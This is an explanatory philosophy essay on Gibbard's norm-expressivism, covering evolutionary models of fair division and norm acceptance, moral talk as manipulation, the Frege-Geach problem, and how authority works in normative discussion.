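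Two people who can agree beforehand to claim 5 each would each get 5. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because claiming 6 against a 5 yields nothing and claiming 4 gives up a unit. Suppose such people claim 4 whenever they meet someone they can't reach an agreement with. They then do as well as their neighbours in those meetings and one unit better when they meet each other. If the capacity to make and keep agreements lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 units per meeting, it is still a net benefit when more than a tenth of their meetings are with others who have it, which might easily happen if they deal mainly with relatives. So selection could favour people who can be influenced by discussion, but only where they meet each other often enough.

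The capacity is also useful when the shares that people expect vary. If the forager who found the hive expects 6 today and his companion will expect 6 tomorrow, they can each average 5 by taking turns, but a rigid habit of claiming 5 would break the arrangement on the first day. Gibbard's argument is most persuasive for cases like this, where circumstances change and people have to keep working out what to expect of each other.

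Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, survey models of the same game, which they call Divide-the-Dollar. Any pair of claims that uses up the whole sum is an equilibrium, meaning neither person can gain by changing his claim alone, so assuming that people choose rationally doesn't single out the equal split. Evolutionary models can single it out in several ways. In one model, which includes no discussion, people deal mostly with their neighbours and copy what works, so those who ask for half meet others who ask for half. In another, also without discussion, small random shocks disturb the population, and over the long run it spends most of its time with everybody asking for half.

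These models compete with Gibbard's argument because they explain fair dealing without supposing that anyone accepts a norm. They predict that people in interchangeable positions will often divide things equally whether or not they argue about fairness, and that the division will vary with the rest of their social life. Some evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a windfall and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. University students around the world mostly offer about half and often reject much smaller offers. In small-scale societies, anthropologists have found widely varying behavior, apparently influenced by other aspects of life in each society.

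The experiments also show that emotions play a part. Players who reject insulting offers report being angry. When each player can pay into a common pool that benefits everyone, contributions fall from round to round, but they stay high or even rise if players can pay to fine those who contribute little. Gibbard would expect this if anger and the fear of it enforce what people think others owe them. But the players generally can't talk to each other, so the results are little evidence about the role of discussion, which sets his theory apart.

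### Representing and coordinating

Gibbard also uses the evolutionary story to support a conclusion about what normative words mean. Some states of mind have the function of representing the world. A belief that there is a leopard nearby fulfills that function when there is a leopard nearby, and any explanation of why we can form such beliefs has to mention things like leopards. Accepting a norm has a different function. We can explain why the people at the table came to agree about resentment by what each of them gains from having attitudes that fit the others', without mentioning any fact that resentment is unwarranted. Likewise, people in the honey game end up claiming 5 because clashing claims leave them with nothing, and saying that 5 is the fair share adds nothing to this explanation.

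Gibbard follows the expressivist strategy of explaining normative judgments by explaining the state of mind they express. If these judgments were beliefs about a special kind of fact, we would need to explain how an evolved animal came to detect such facts, and Gibbard finds no such ability in the biological picture of human beings. That picture does include people who have to decide what to do and how to feel, and who need to make some of these decisions together.

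The contrast between representing and coordinating is less sharp than this suggests, because the same thing can do both. Harms and Skyrms discuss a game devised by David Lewis, in which one player sees which of two states the world is in and the other has to choose the act that suits that state. The first player can send a red or a blue signal. Neither color means anything at the start, and either code works equally well if both players use it. Once a population has settled on red for the first state, a red signal means both that the world is in the first state and that the receiver should perform the first act. The signal exists only because it coordinates people, but it is still false if the first player sends it when the world is in the second state.

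Vervet monkeys give different cries for pythons, eagles and leopards, and a monkey that hears the leopard cry runs up the nearest tree. Harms (1999) argues in *The Evolution of Normative Systems* that this cry is true in exactly the circumstances where running up a tree was advantageous in the past, so its evolutionary history gives it a truth condition even though it has no grammar. He extends the account to norms. If people who cooperated evolved a mechanism that detects cheating and makes them indignant, indignation would have the function of occurring when someone has broken the cooperative rule. It would be accurate when someone has and mistaken otherwise, whatever the indignant person or his culture thought. Harms thinks philosophers have missed that evolved design provides rules of this kind, which exist independently of culture but which people can violate, unlike the physical laws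 that govern a falling stone.

Harms accepts that norms have evolved functions but draws the opposite conclusion from Gibbard's. His argument shows that a state can have a coordinating function and still represent something. But on his account, indignation often represents something other than what people disagree about. Suppose that for thousands of years the strongest man in a band took the best of the food, and that indignation at anyone who resisted him evolved to enforce the arrangement. If a woman refuses to hand over her share, indignation at her is accurate by Harms's standard. Yet she can know the whole evolutionary history and still think nobody should be indignant with her. Harms allows that no general norm requires people to use their traits as evolution designed them, and that the rules of evolved design may not always be what people are worrying about.

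Other defenders of normative facts might identify them with facts about which norms would enable people to coordinate well, and say that normative judgments have the function of tracking those facts. But a norm of cheerful submission to a bully might let people coordinate smoothly, and two villagers could agree that it does while disagreeing about whether it makes sense to submit.

In both cases the reply on Gibbard's behalf depends on the point he takes from Moore, that people can agree on all the natural facts and still disagree about what to do. The evolutionary argument makes special normative facts look unnecessary, but without Moore's point it wouldn't show that normative judgments state no facts. Biology alone couldn't settle what the judgments mean either. In the Berkeley lectures, Gibbard adds a stage between natural science and normative inquiry that he calls interpretation. At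 this stage we take some of what goes on in a person's head to be judgments that we can agree or disagree with.

### Moral talk as manipulation

So far the argument has treated speakers and hearers as partners. But in the honey game, a division of 6 and 4 coordinates people just as well as an equal one, and someone who can persuade others that he deserves 6 will get 6.

In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that animal signals are mainly attempts to influence other animals to the signaler's advantage, not to inform them. Cronk's *Evolutionary Theories of Morality and the Manipulative Use of Signals* (1994) applied this idea to moral talk. As Nietzsche observed, people praise a neighbour's selflessness because they benefit from it. Cronk doesn't think such people have to be insincere, and a speaker who believes his own self-serving moral claims is likely to be more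 effective.

The theory predicts how loud moral signals will be. When sender and receiver want the same thing, a faint signal is enough, as when a couple at a dinner party exchange a glance that means it is time to go home. When their interests conflict, receivers learn to resist and senders respond with louder signals, until they sound like revivalist preachers. The loudest moral proclamations should therefore come from those who stand to gain the most at their hearers' expense. Cronk's best example is the duty to support one's aging parents. Children might exaggerate their devotion to keep receiving benefits from their parents. If so, those with rich parents should be the most vocal, and siblings should compete in their declarations wherever parents can favour one child over another. Alternatively, parents might be trying to influence their children, and should insist on the duty most when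 they have little to offer in return.

Rappaport, an anthropologist, replied in the same journal that Cronk had adopted a bad definition of manipulation. If any attempt to get others to cooperate counts as manipulation, all social life is manipulative and the claim is trivial. If manipulation means something narrower, such as deceiving people, it can only work where most signals are honest, because people stop responding to signals they don't trust. Rappaport also doubts the prediction about loudness. Everybody who receives messages also sends them and knows the tricks, so people would soon learn to distrust loud, repetitive messages. He explains Cronk's example differently too. Poor men in an Indian village may expect little support in old age because their sons will be poor too, and adults generally look after their parents because they love them.

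Rappaport is right about the definition. Manipulation does depend on honesty, as he says, but there can still be plenty of it, because people can trust talk in general when they can check parts of it. If a neighbour lies about where the water is, someone will find out by the afternoon. But nobody can go and look to see whether sons owe their fathers a tenth of the harvest, as he claims. They can only check whether he supported his own father. This is one reason to give more weight to what people sacrifice for a norm than to how warmly they recommend it. Cronk makes a similar point about moral signals that are hard to fake.

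The manipulation theory also depends on something like Gibbard's theory. The forager who gives in and accepts 4 units does worse than under an equal split, but better than in a quarrel. Moral persuasion favors skilled speakers partly because their hearers want to agree on something. A speaker can therefore use the same sentence to manipulate hearers and to coordinate with them, which is also why the persuasive powers of AI systems matter to this subject.

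Rappaport's other example, ritual, is harder for both theories. He argues that participants in a ritual send messages mainly to themselves. They mostly did not create the words and movements, and by performing them each person indicates to himself and to the congregation that he accepts the order the ritual expresses. If this is right, people can come to accept a shared norm publicly without anyone having argued for it. Gibbard was aware that discussion might not be the only route, and in 1990 he published an article entitled *Norms, Discussion, and Ritual: Evolutionary Puzzles*.

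### Learning the local rules

Another group of theories gives discussion a smaller role. Every culture appears to have norms of some sort, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, although what they require varies a great deal. The economist Paul Seabright (2006), writing about Ken Binmore's theory of fairness, compares this with language. Even if humans have a language instinct, genes don't determine whether someone speaks French or Japanese, and he argues that they almost certainly don't fix the precise content of fairness rules either. People pass those rules on by teaching, persuading and imitating.

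Theorists of gene-culture coevolution add that the norms people passed on then influenced their genetic evolution. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model, which Cronk describes, that punishment can stabilize almost any costly behavior, even one that benefits nobody, if people also punish those who fail to punish. Groups can therefore settle into different norms and keep them even when people move between groups, because newcomers adopt the local norms. Groups whose norms help them grow may then spread at the expense of others. People who quickly learned and followed the local rules would avoid a lot of punishment, so selection would favor what researchers call norm psychology, a set of dispositions to look for rules, follow them and enforce them.

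This theory predicts that people should pick up rules from very little evidence, treat arbitrary ones as binding, and object when a third party breaks them. Young children do something like this. In experiments the psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2008, an adult showed children how to play a new game, and a puppet then played it differently. Three-year-olds protested, and some told the puppet how the game was supposed to go, although the rule was arbitrary and the puppet's mistake did them no harm.

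Such children have learned a norm without working it out with anyone in discussion. Gene-culture theories seem better suited to explaining how people internalize norms than how they accept them. They also explain harmful norms more easily than Gibbard does, because if punishment can stabilize any norm, we should expect some groups to have norms that make everybody worse off. Gibbard explains more about how people get rid of such norms by arguing about them.

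*Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) illustrates the division of labour with a simulation. Individuals live in groups and decide whether to join a collective effort and whether to punish those who don't. Each tries to maximize a combination of material payoff and the value of following the group's norm. At first individuals give the norm no weight, but the weight each gives it can evolve. Caring about the norm for its own sake evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more readily in groups that encouraged members to punish free riders than in groups that only encouraged them to take part. Most individuals ended up caring moderately, but in some runs a few would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few ignored norms completely. The model includes no discussion, so if it describes our ancestors accurately, they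 could have internalized norms long before they could accept any.

Cronk doubts that cultural selection among groups explains as much as its proponents claim. He knows of no society in which people cooperate in complex ways without being moved by kinship, reputation, coercion or their own immediate benefit. He interprets historical practices that look like self-sacrifice for the group, such as lavish royal funerals, as rulers advertising themselves. He accepts that selection among groups helped states to spread once they existed, but thinks it can't explain how they arose.

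### Demands that seem to come from outside

People who like chocolate ice cream don't usually mind if others prefer vanilla, but moral norms seem to bind us whether or not we like them, and to bind others too. In a 2018 article, *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis*, the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford calls this externalization and argues that it needs its own evolutionary explanation, because selection could have made people helpful simply by giving them a strong desire to help.

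Stanford's explanation concerns how people choose partners. A person with a strong private desire to share food would be easy to exploit, because the desire wouldn't make her expect others to share. If she instead experiences sharing as something everyone must do, she shares and also avoids people who don't, so generous people end up dealing with one another. Stanford thinks this was especially valuable when people were adopting new norms quickly or extending old ones to unfamiliar cases. Because the same attitude guides both conduct and the choice of partners, his theory predicts that the more a norm motivates someone, the more she should use it in deciding whom to deal with.

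Externalizing a norm might also be useful as a commitment. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988, as Cronk reports, that moral feelings help people make promises that others can believe. Frank starts with a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. Both would be better off if the victim could bind himself to stay silent. An honest temperament makes promises believable in everyday life, because an honest person won't cheat even when she would gain by it, and people who recognize her honesty will do business with her. Someone who thinks honesty is required of her, whatever she wants, is harder to tempt than someone who merely enjoys being honest. The theory depends on other people being able to tell the difference, so it predicts that they attend closely to signs of commitment that are hard to fake.

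Gibbard can accept much of this, because stating a norm already involves a demand on the hearer, and people who demand of others what they demand of themselves are useful partners. For Stanford, the demand serves to protect generous people from being exploited, as in the shared drain case, where each household does better by staying indoors. But for Gibbard, it primarily serves to bring people to the same judgment, as in the honey game, where nobody wants to depart from an agreement once it exists. Real communities face both problems, and a capacity that helped with one could have spread partly because it also helped with the other.

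### How much is speculation

The best evidence for Gibbard's own version would show that talk changes what people do even when nothing forces them to keep to what they have said, and there is some evidence of this kind. In 1995 David Sally reviewed several decades of experiments on situations in which each person does better by not cooperating, and found that letting participants discuss the problem raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Simple game theory doesn't predict this, since promises made in these discussions aren't enforceable, but we would expect it if people tend to be governed by what they work out together.

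But this evidence is about people today. Talk might move us because selection favoured a special capacity for it or, as Blackburn would say, because we are intelligent, use language and care about what others think. In the second case, coordination would be an effect of the capacity but not its evolved function. We have no fossil record of conversations, and showing that a trait is useful now doesn't show that selection preserved it for that use. Gibbard's critics have similar difficulties. Cronk wrote in 1994 that theory in this area was far ahead of empirical tests, and Harms and Skyrms described their account of moral language as only a beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* warns that scientific explanations of morality often depend on controversial philosophical assumptions. The dispute between Gibbard and Harms over what an evolved function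 implies is an example.

The simulations don't settle the matter either. Their agents can copy, punish or send a red signal, but no agent in the models described here can ask another for a reason and change its own mind on hearing the answer. A model of Gibbard's conjecture would have to compare agents who can do that with agents who only copy and punish.

Not all of Gibbard's theory depends on his evolutionary story. If the capacity to accept norms turned out to be a by-product of general intelligence, people could still be expressing their acceptance of norms when they call an act wrong, and coordinating by doing so. The discovery would mainly weaken his argument that normative judgments don't represent facts, because that argument relies on what the capacity evolved to do.

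## Why normative discussion demands consistency

The agents in the evolutionary models can copy and punish one another, but they can't ask for reasons. People do ask, often because a speaker's remark doesn't fit something he said earlier. Gibbard thinks such demands for consistency are a large part of what brings people to share norms.

### Taking a position

Suppose Tom tells his flatmates that lying is wrong. He is expressing his acceptance of a norm. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats an assertion as a proposal to add a proposition to the common ground, meaning what everyone in the conversation openly takes for granted. In his 2022 replies to commentators, Gibbard adapts this idea by also putting states of mind into the common ground, including emotional attitudes and the acceptance of norms. So Tom is also proposing that they all be against lying, and if nobody objects, they will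 go on as if they were.

A speaker who meets resistance can retreat to a claim about himself. In Gibbard's example, someone who says "That's funny" about a joke is proposing that everyone find it funny. If nobody laughs, he may fall back on "Well, it's funny to me", which changes the subject to his own sense of humour. Tom could similarly say that he personally dislikes lying. He would then have nothing to defend, but he would no longer be asking anything of his flatmates.

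In a dialogue from *Normative Language in Context*, Alice says that Sally must give a certain share of her income to the poor, and Bert says that Sally can give less. They agree about what Sally earns and what the poor need. It is hard to say what Alice's claim describes, if it describes anything. If she were describing her own moral standards, Bert could accept everything she said and keep his own. If she were describing standards that they share, Bert could contradict her, but she would not have been entitled to make the claim before finding out what he thinks. The natural diagnosis is that they disagree about which norms to accept. This diagnosis doesn't require expressivism. The paper defends contextualism, on which a sentence with "must" describes whichever body of norms the context supplies, and speakers use such sentences to negotiate which one that will be.

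Once Tom has said that lying is wrong, his flatmates can hold him to it. Last month he had his little brother tell the landlord that Tom was out when he was at home. When Priya reminds him of this, he can admit that he did wrong, give up the claim that lying is wrong, or say that getting somebody else to lie is different. Each answer commits him to something further. If he says that it's different, he can't consistently complain when Priya gets her sister to tell him, falsely, that Priya has paid the electricity bill.

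### How the demand helps a group agree

Gibbard calls these demands reciprocal, since everyone in the discussion both makes them and faces them. The two foragers with their ten units of honey illustrate why a group would gain from the practice. The one who found the hive argues that the finder should get six. The next day his companion finds a hive, and the first man argues for equal shares. If nobody could object, he would in effect be asking for more honey on both days, and his companion couldn't use the first day's agreement to predict the second day's. Because his companion can object, he has to pick one rule for both days, so both men know what to expect. If they find hives equally often, either rule gives each of them an average of five units.

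People can discuss only a few of the situations they will meet. The demand for consistency extends an agreement about those few to many others. It also discourages self-serving norms, because whoever proposes one must accept it when the positions are reversed. This protection is incomplete, since a forager who finds nearly all the hives can consistently support a norm that favours finders.

Consistency doesn't guarantee agreement. In his 2022 replies, Gibbard compares an egoist, who gives other people's interests no weight of their own in deciding what to do, with someone who thinks everybody's interests count. Both can be consistent. Priya makes progress with Tom because he already agrees that it would be wrong of her to have her sister deceive him about the bill, and she can argue from that.

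The demand for consistency also affects which norms a person accepts in the first place, since on Gibbard's 1990 definition it helps produce the disposition to avow a norm. Tom may have had no view about getting others to lie until Priya raised it. He has one after answering her, and the next time the landlord knocks he may anticipate her question. He may also get better at thinking up distinctions, like the lawyer in Haidt's account of moral reasoning, but each distinction is itself a position that Priya can hold him to.

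None of this depends on expressivism. As Morris notes, Gibbard grants that people could coordinate just as well if they were able to grasp normative facts and tell each other about them, supposing there were any. Such people would want consistency because two reports that contradict each other can't both be right. But if Tom's claims don't report facts, Gibbard has to explain what it is for them to conflict, and why it matters if they do.

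### What a judgment rules out

Gibbard explains conflict using fact-norm worlds, each of which pairs a complete way the facts might be with a complete system of norms. A system contains norms that forbid, require and permit, and rankings that determine which norm takes precedence when two clash. Nobody has a complete system of norms or a complete set of beliefs about the facts. Gibbard therefore represents a person's opinions by the fact-norm worlds they don't rule out, much as one could describe a detective's progress by listing the suspects she hasn't cleared.

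In the cake case, for example, suppose that the friend either asked before taking the cake or didn't, and that there are only two norm systems to consider. One permits resentment of people who take cake without asking, and the other never permits resentment over cake. Pairing each possibility about the friend with each norm system gives four pairs. Someone who judges that the resentment is warranted rules out every pair except the one in which the friend didn't ask and the first system holds.

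A guest who was out of the room thinks that if the friend didn't ask, the resentment is warranted. This rules out only the pair in which the friend didn't ask and the second system holds. Then somebody tells him that the friend didn't ask, which rules out both pairs in which the friend did. One pair remains, so the guest judges that the resentment is warranted. He has drawn a normative conclusion from a fact and a conditional, both of which worked by ruling out pairs.

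The same method handles an argument that has troubled expressivists for decades:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Holding the facts fixed, we can sort norm systems by whether they forbid each of the two acts. "Forbid" is shorthand here, since on the 1990 account a system's norms for guilt and resentment determine whether an act is wrong according to that system.

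| Norm system | Lying is wrong | If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong | Getting your brother to lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids both | stays | stays | stays |
| Forbids only lying | stays | goes | goes |
| Forbids only getting him to lie | goes | stays | stays |
| Permits both | goes | stays | goes |

The claim that lying is wrong rules out the two systems that permit lying. The conditional rules out only the system that forbids lying but permits getting your brother to lie. Accepting both premises therefore leaves only the system that forbids both acts. The argument is valid on Gibbard's account because the premises have already ruled out both systems that permit getting your brother to lie, which are the only ones the conclusion rules out.

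Suppose that Tom accepts both premises and denies the conclusion. The premises leave him only one of the four systems, and it forbids getting his brother to lie, so his denial rules it out too. He has made a mistake somewhere, but the table doesn't show which of his three judgments to give up. Priya may have an opinion about which one it should be.

### The Frege–Geach problem

The argument about lying is a version of one that the British philosopher Peter Geach made in the 1960s against emotivism and related views. He drew on a point from the German logician Gottlob Frege. Somebody who says "If it's raining, the match is off" doesn't assert that it's raining, so the meaning of "it's raining" can't depend on the speaker's asserting it. Likewise, somebody who says "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" doesn't express disapproval of lying, and may think there is nothing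 wrong with it.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that "wrong" gets its meaning from the disapproval it expresses. The word would express disapproval in the first premise but would have to mean something else in the second. The argument would then be no better than this one: the heron is standing on a bank, banks lend money, so the heron is standing on something that lends money. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, says that the difficulty arises for any theory that explains a sentence's meaning by what a speaker does in uttering it, such as expressing an attitude. According to Hallich, an expressivist has to reconcile three requirements: the moral word must be evaluative in the first premise, the sentence "lying is bad" must mean the same in both premises, and the argument must be valid.

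Gibbard can say all of this with his fact-norm worlds. Wherever it occurs, "Lying is wrong" picks out the systems that forbid lying. On its own, the sentence rules out all other systems. After "if", it helps determine which combination the whole conditional rules out. The speaker's attitude differs between the two cases, but the sentence contributes the same thing to both.

Sinnott-Armstrong agreed that this works as far as it goes and improves on many earlier versions of expressivism. But he doubted that the formal account had anything to do with expressivism. Someone could say that to believe one event caused another is to rule out certain combinations of causal laws and other facts. Arguments about causes would then be valid for the same reason as the argument about lying, and a person who thought causal claims describe an independent world could accept every step. Sinnott-Armstrong is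 right. The formal account solves a logical problem that expressivists had, but a realist can use the same solution. Only Gibbard's account of the state of mind in which a person rules out norm systems can make the theory expressivist.

Charlow (2013), in *The problem with the Frege–Geach problem*, argues that Gibbard's expressivism still faces at least one version of that problem. A much-discussed version concerns the word "not". Tom might have no view about lying, think that lying isn't wrong, or think that not lying is wrong. An emotivist who has only disapproval to work with can say that in the first case Tom lacks disapproval of lying, and that in the third he disapproves of not lying, but has no way to describe the second. Gibbard can describe it as Tom ruling out the systems of norms that forbid lying. But a critic can still ask why ruling out the systems that forbid lying should conflict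 with ruling out the systems that permit it, when each is just an attitude a person might have. Replying that together they rule out every system only restates the conflict.

Gibbard's later work offers more of an answer. Schroeter and Schroeter's *Is Gibbard a Realist?* explains that he came to base his solution on consistency in planning. In their example, a man who decides to court a woman commits himself not to intend anything incompatible with courting her. Gibbard builds a logic of plans on commitments of this kind, and it mirrors the logic of belief. He has since given up the word "plan". In his newer terms, to forbid oneself an act is to strike it off the list of options and to permit it is to leave it on, so nobody can both forbid and permit the same act on one list.

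Warren suggests that the inferences people make with the moral "ought" give the word its meaning, so an argument like the one about lying is valid because of the rules for using the word. He claims that this is simpler than Gibbard's approach and avoids the problem about permission. But like Gibbard's definitions, it leaves open why anyone should mind breaking the rules, a question Sinnott-Armstrong pressed hardest.

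### What is wrong with inconsistency

A descriptivist can reply to Tom that his three judgments can't all be true, and that the point of moral inquiry is to find out the truth. In 1990 Gibbard couldn't say this, because he held that normative judgments were neither true nor false, so he gave a practical reply. Someone who asserts inconsistent normative judgments will find it hard to avoid either opting out of normative discussion or discovering that "I can no longer get others to take my claims seriously" (p. 290, quoted in Sinnott-Armstrong). People need the benefits of normative discussion, so they have reason to avoid both outcomes. Gibbard adds that inconsistency brings a special kind of self-frustration that people can't live with.

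Sinnott-Armstrong objects that inconsistent people often face no such consequences. Their hearers may not notice, or may have good reasons to go on talking with them, as he does when his boss or a friend says inconsistent things. In politics, inconsistent moral views sometimes seem necessary for success. Inconsistent speakers also need not feel frustrated if their views are popular and don't much affect their lives. Something is still wrong with their beliefs, and Gibbard hasn't said what it is.

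The boss is a weaker counterexample than he looks to Gibbard's claim that inconsistent speakers either drop out of the discussion or stop being taken seriously, because Sinnott-Armstrong could keep talking to his boss while privately ignoring what he says about fairness. The politician is a better counterexample, because voters may take him very seriously.

A defender of Gibbard can answer that the benefit comes from the general rule and needn't appear in every instance. A driver who fails to signal on an empty road harms nobody, but drivers are poor judges of when a road is empty, so a rule of signalling only when somebody is watching would work much worse than a rule of always signalling. People similarly misjudge what their hearers will notice. If speakers kept to their earlier statements only when they expected someone to notice a change, nobody could rely on an agreement for long. So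 a group does well to teach its members to always be consistent, and to criticize even harmless lapses.

This reply also suggests how to interpret Sinnott-Armstrong's insistence that something is still wrong with the successful politician's beliefs. His claim is itself normative, so on Gibbard's theory he is expressing his acceptance of a norm against inconsistency, one with no exception for people who get away with it. The general benefit explains why most of us accept such a norm.

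This reply doesn't show that the politician has a reason of his own to change. That isn't much of an objection to Gibbard in particular, since a descriptivist who tells the politician that one of his beliefs must be false may not persuade him to change either. However, the reply assumes that speakers need the discussion and mind being ignored, which is true of people but may not be true of a chatbot.

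The more serious limit is that practical benefits are too weak to justify a strict demand for consistency. A rule that we justify by its benefits should give way when breaking it would be more beneficial. Two sisters might hold inconsistent views about who deserved their mother's house, and get on much better than they would if they worked the matter out, but their views would still be inconsistent. Blomfield (2009), in *Norm-Expressivism and the Frege-Geach Problem*, makes a similar criticism of Gibbard. She thinks his formal account is broadly right, but that practical considerations are too weak to support consistency among all possible normative judgments. The general benefit of consistency explains why people care about it and enforce it, but it can't be what makes two judgments inconsistent.

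The philosopher Carlsmith asks why people who don't believe in an objective normative reality should want their values to be consistent. One common answer is that inconsistent preferences leave a person open to a series of trades that returns him to where he started with less money. Another is that people happen to prefer consistency. Carlsmith finds neither answer satisfying. The worry about trades resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's worry about politics, in that a person who is never offered the trades loses no money.

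### Truth and conflict

Gibbard no longer denies that normative judgments can be true. In his 2022 replies, he says that calling something true is mainly a matter of agreeing with it, so anyone who agrees that lying is wrong can call that claim true. He also requires that there be a completely specific way for things to be that the claim either fits or fails to fit, which means that somebody with an opinion on everything would have to agree or disagree with it. "The keys might be on the shelf" fails this test. It can be a good thing to say even when the keys are in the car, but a person who knew everything would have no use for it. Normative claims pass because somebody who had decided what to do in every situation a person could face would agree or disagree with each of them, and so they have the same logic as ordinary statements.

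Gibbard used to allow that normative truths were facts, but he now thinks this was a mistake, because the word "fact" belongs in contrasts such as the one between the news pages and the opinion pages. Tristram McPherson, in the same volume, argues that expressivists needn't commit themselves to truth either, since people can plan and coordinate with rules of inference alone. Gibbard concedes much of this, including that claims about what might be so obey some rules of inference without being true or false in his full sense. But he sees no reason to stop treating normative claims as true or false when they behave that way in every logical respect.

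So Gibbard can now tell Tom that his three judgments can't all be true. The descriptivist gives the same reply, but Gibbard can't use it to explain why the judgments are inconsistent. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency* (2015), Baker and Woods ask whether two sentences are inconsistent because they can't both be true, or can't both be true because they are inconsistent. Realists usually give the first answer and expressivists the second. Gibbard explains truth through agreement among fully decided opinions, so he needs a separate explanation of what makes opinions conflict.

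Baker and Woods think that he is entitled to do this, because states of mind can conflict in ways that don't depend on truth. Suppose a man is 60 percent confident that it will rain and 50 percent confident that it won't. Being 60 percent confident isn't the same as believing that there is a 60 percent chance, so neither state is a false belief. But if he is willing to pay according to his confidence, he will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 50 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. He will then have spent £1.10 for a guaranteed £1. Someone who prefers pizza to ice cream, ice cream to cake and cake to pizza has a similar problem when offered all three, because whichever they choose, they prefer one of the others.

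Mark Schroeder, to whom Baker and Woods are responding, holds that expressivists may appeal only to the kind of conflict that arises when a person has the same attitude to inconsistent contents, such as believing that it's raining and believing that it isn't. The rain and pizza cases clearly involve conflict, but not of this kind. Schroeder's kind also needs explaining, because a person can suppose that it's raining while believing that it isn't, and there is nothing wrong with that.

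Baker and Woods sketch two explanations of what is wrong with holding conflicting attitudes, and they disagree with each other about which is better. One is that conflicting attitudes make a person hard to interpret, because it is unclear what he could be thinking. The other is that such attitudes can't do their job, as when intentions meant to direct a person's actions direct him to undo what he has just done. Baker and Woods also distinguish conflict in general from logical inconsistency, and they think realists are in the same position. "This is water" and "This is not H2O" can't both be true, but it took chemistry to find that out. "This is water" and "This is not water" are logically inconsistent because of the word "not". Similarly, an expressivist can say that attitudes conflict for many reasons, and that the conflict is logical when it is due to words such as "not" and "if".

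This explains much of what the appeal to general benefit left out in Tom's case. He has ruled out every norm system, so he has nothing to guide him when the landlord knocks, whether or not Priya has noticed the inconsistency. The defect is harder to find when someone's inconsistent judgments concern matters he will never have to act on. The expressivist can then say only that the judgments would fail him if he needed them. The boss in Sinnott-Armstrong's example does have to act on his judgments. If he holds that everyone who worked hardest should get a bonus, that nobody worked harder than the night shift, and that the night shift should get nothing, his staff may keep agreeing with him, but neither he nor they can tell from his principles whom to pay.

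## Authority and the limits of a community of judgment

Priya could change Tom's mind about lying because he already agreed that it would be wrong of her to have her sister deceive him. Many arguments start from less agreement. Gibbard therefore has to explain what one speaker can ask of another when their norms differ, and what entitles her to ask it.

### What a speaker demands

Suppose Priya keeps a mental tally of favours and has come to resent her friend Leila, who owes her three. Her aunt tells her that it makes no sense to resent a friend over that. This is a conversational demand, and Priya has to accept the norm or defend the tally. If she replied "How interesting that you feel that way", she would be treating the remark as information about her aunt's feelings, and her aunt could fairly complain that Priya had missed the point.

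A speaker can accept a norm without demanding that others accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines someone saying that people ought to use chopsticks in Chinese restaurants, "but you do what you want". Such a demand also appears in theories other than Gibbard's. In *Attitude, Affect, and Authority*, Kalderon describes a man called Edgar who accepts that people's rights over their own persons make abortion permissible. When Edgar says so, he conveys a way of seeing the case that is shaped by feeling, and he implicitly demands that others come to respond as he does.

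Without some backing, a demand is only pressure. Peter Railton (2022), in *Expressivism and Objectivity*, imagines a boss who orders an employee to submit false invoices and reminds him what it would be like to lose his job. The employee may comply, and may even come to share the boss's attitude, but the boss has given him no reason to think that false invoices are ethical. Stevenson's emotivism blurred the difference between reasons and pressure by counting as a reason any statement of fact that a speaker thinks likely to change the hearer's attitudes. Railton sees the start of an answer in Stevenson's remark that moral approval brings a feeling of security when the thing approved of prospers, since fear of dismissal produces nothing like that. Gibbard draws the distinction more directly, in terms of authority. The aunt claims authority because she takes Priya to have reason to give her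 verdict weight. The boss needs only the employee's fear, not respect like Priya's or any view about who judges well.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting* describes another kind of entitlement, the authority to make a claim on someone. It treats this authority and the validity of the claim as notions that we can define only through each other. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, and you don't need to be a good judge of where people should stand. A bystander who remarks that the man ought to get off makes a conversational demand in Gibbard's sense, and for that she does need good judgment. Someone can have one entitlement without the other. Priya, for example, may think that her aunt understands friendship very well and still tell her that it is none of her business.

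### Socratic influence and authority

The aunt could change Priya's mind by asking whether she would like her own sister to keep such a tally on her. Priya would realize that she would hate it and that her own norms count against the tally, and she would give it up. Gibbard calls this Socratic influence. The aunt needs no authority for it, because a stranger's question or a scene in a novel could have prompted the same thought.

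Priya might instead take her aunt's word for it. Her aunt has kept the same friends for forty years, and Priya already believes that people with such a record judge resentment well. Her aunt then has contextual authority, which rests on norms they share, in this case a norm about whom to trust. Patients usually trust a doctor's advice on a similar basis.

Fundamental authority doesn't rest on shared norms. Suppose Priya has thought the tally over, finds nothing in her norms against it, and has no standard by which her aunt counts as an expert. If her aunt thinks the tally is petty, and Priya takes this as some reason to suspect that she herself has gone wrong, she is treating her aunt as having fundamental authority.

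Tanyi (2017), in *Norm-expressivism and regress*, reports that the book applies these distinctions to criticism, which can be contextual, Socratic or fundamental. A fundamental critic claims to see that the other person's norms make no sense, and claims what Gibbard calls "an authority that does not stem from any common acceptance of more fundamental norms" (p. 175). Tanyi thinks the other two kinds require the critic to accept the other person's norms. That seems too strong for the Socratic kind, because the aunt could press Priya on the rules of tallying while thinking all tallies absurd.

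### Why give other people's judgment any weight

Somebody might welcome Socratic questions, defer to the experts that her own norms pick out, and give other people's judgments no further weight. Gibbard argues that she can't hold this position consistently, because she owes her norms to influence of the kind she now refuses. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person has to give her own normative judgment some weight.
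2. Other people largely formed that judgment, and much of their influence reached her before she had any norms by which to assess it.
3. She can't trust her judgment while holding that the influences that formed it deserved no weight.
4. So some people's judgments deserved weight that didn't derive from norms she already shared with them.
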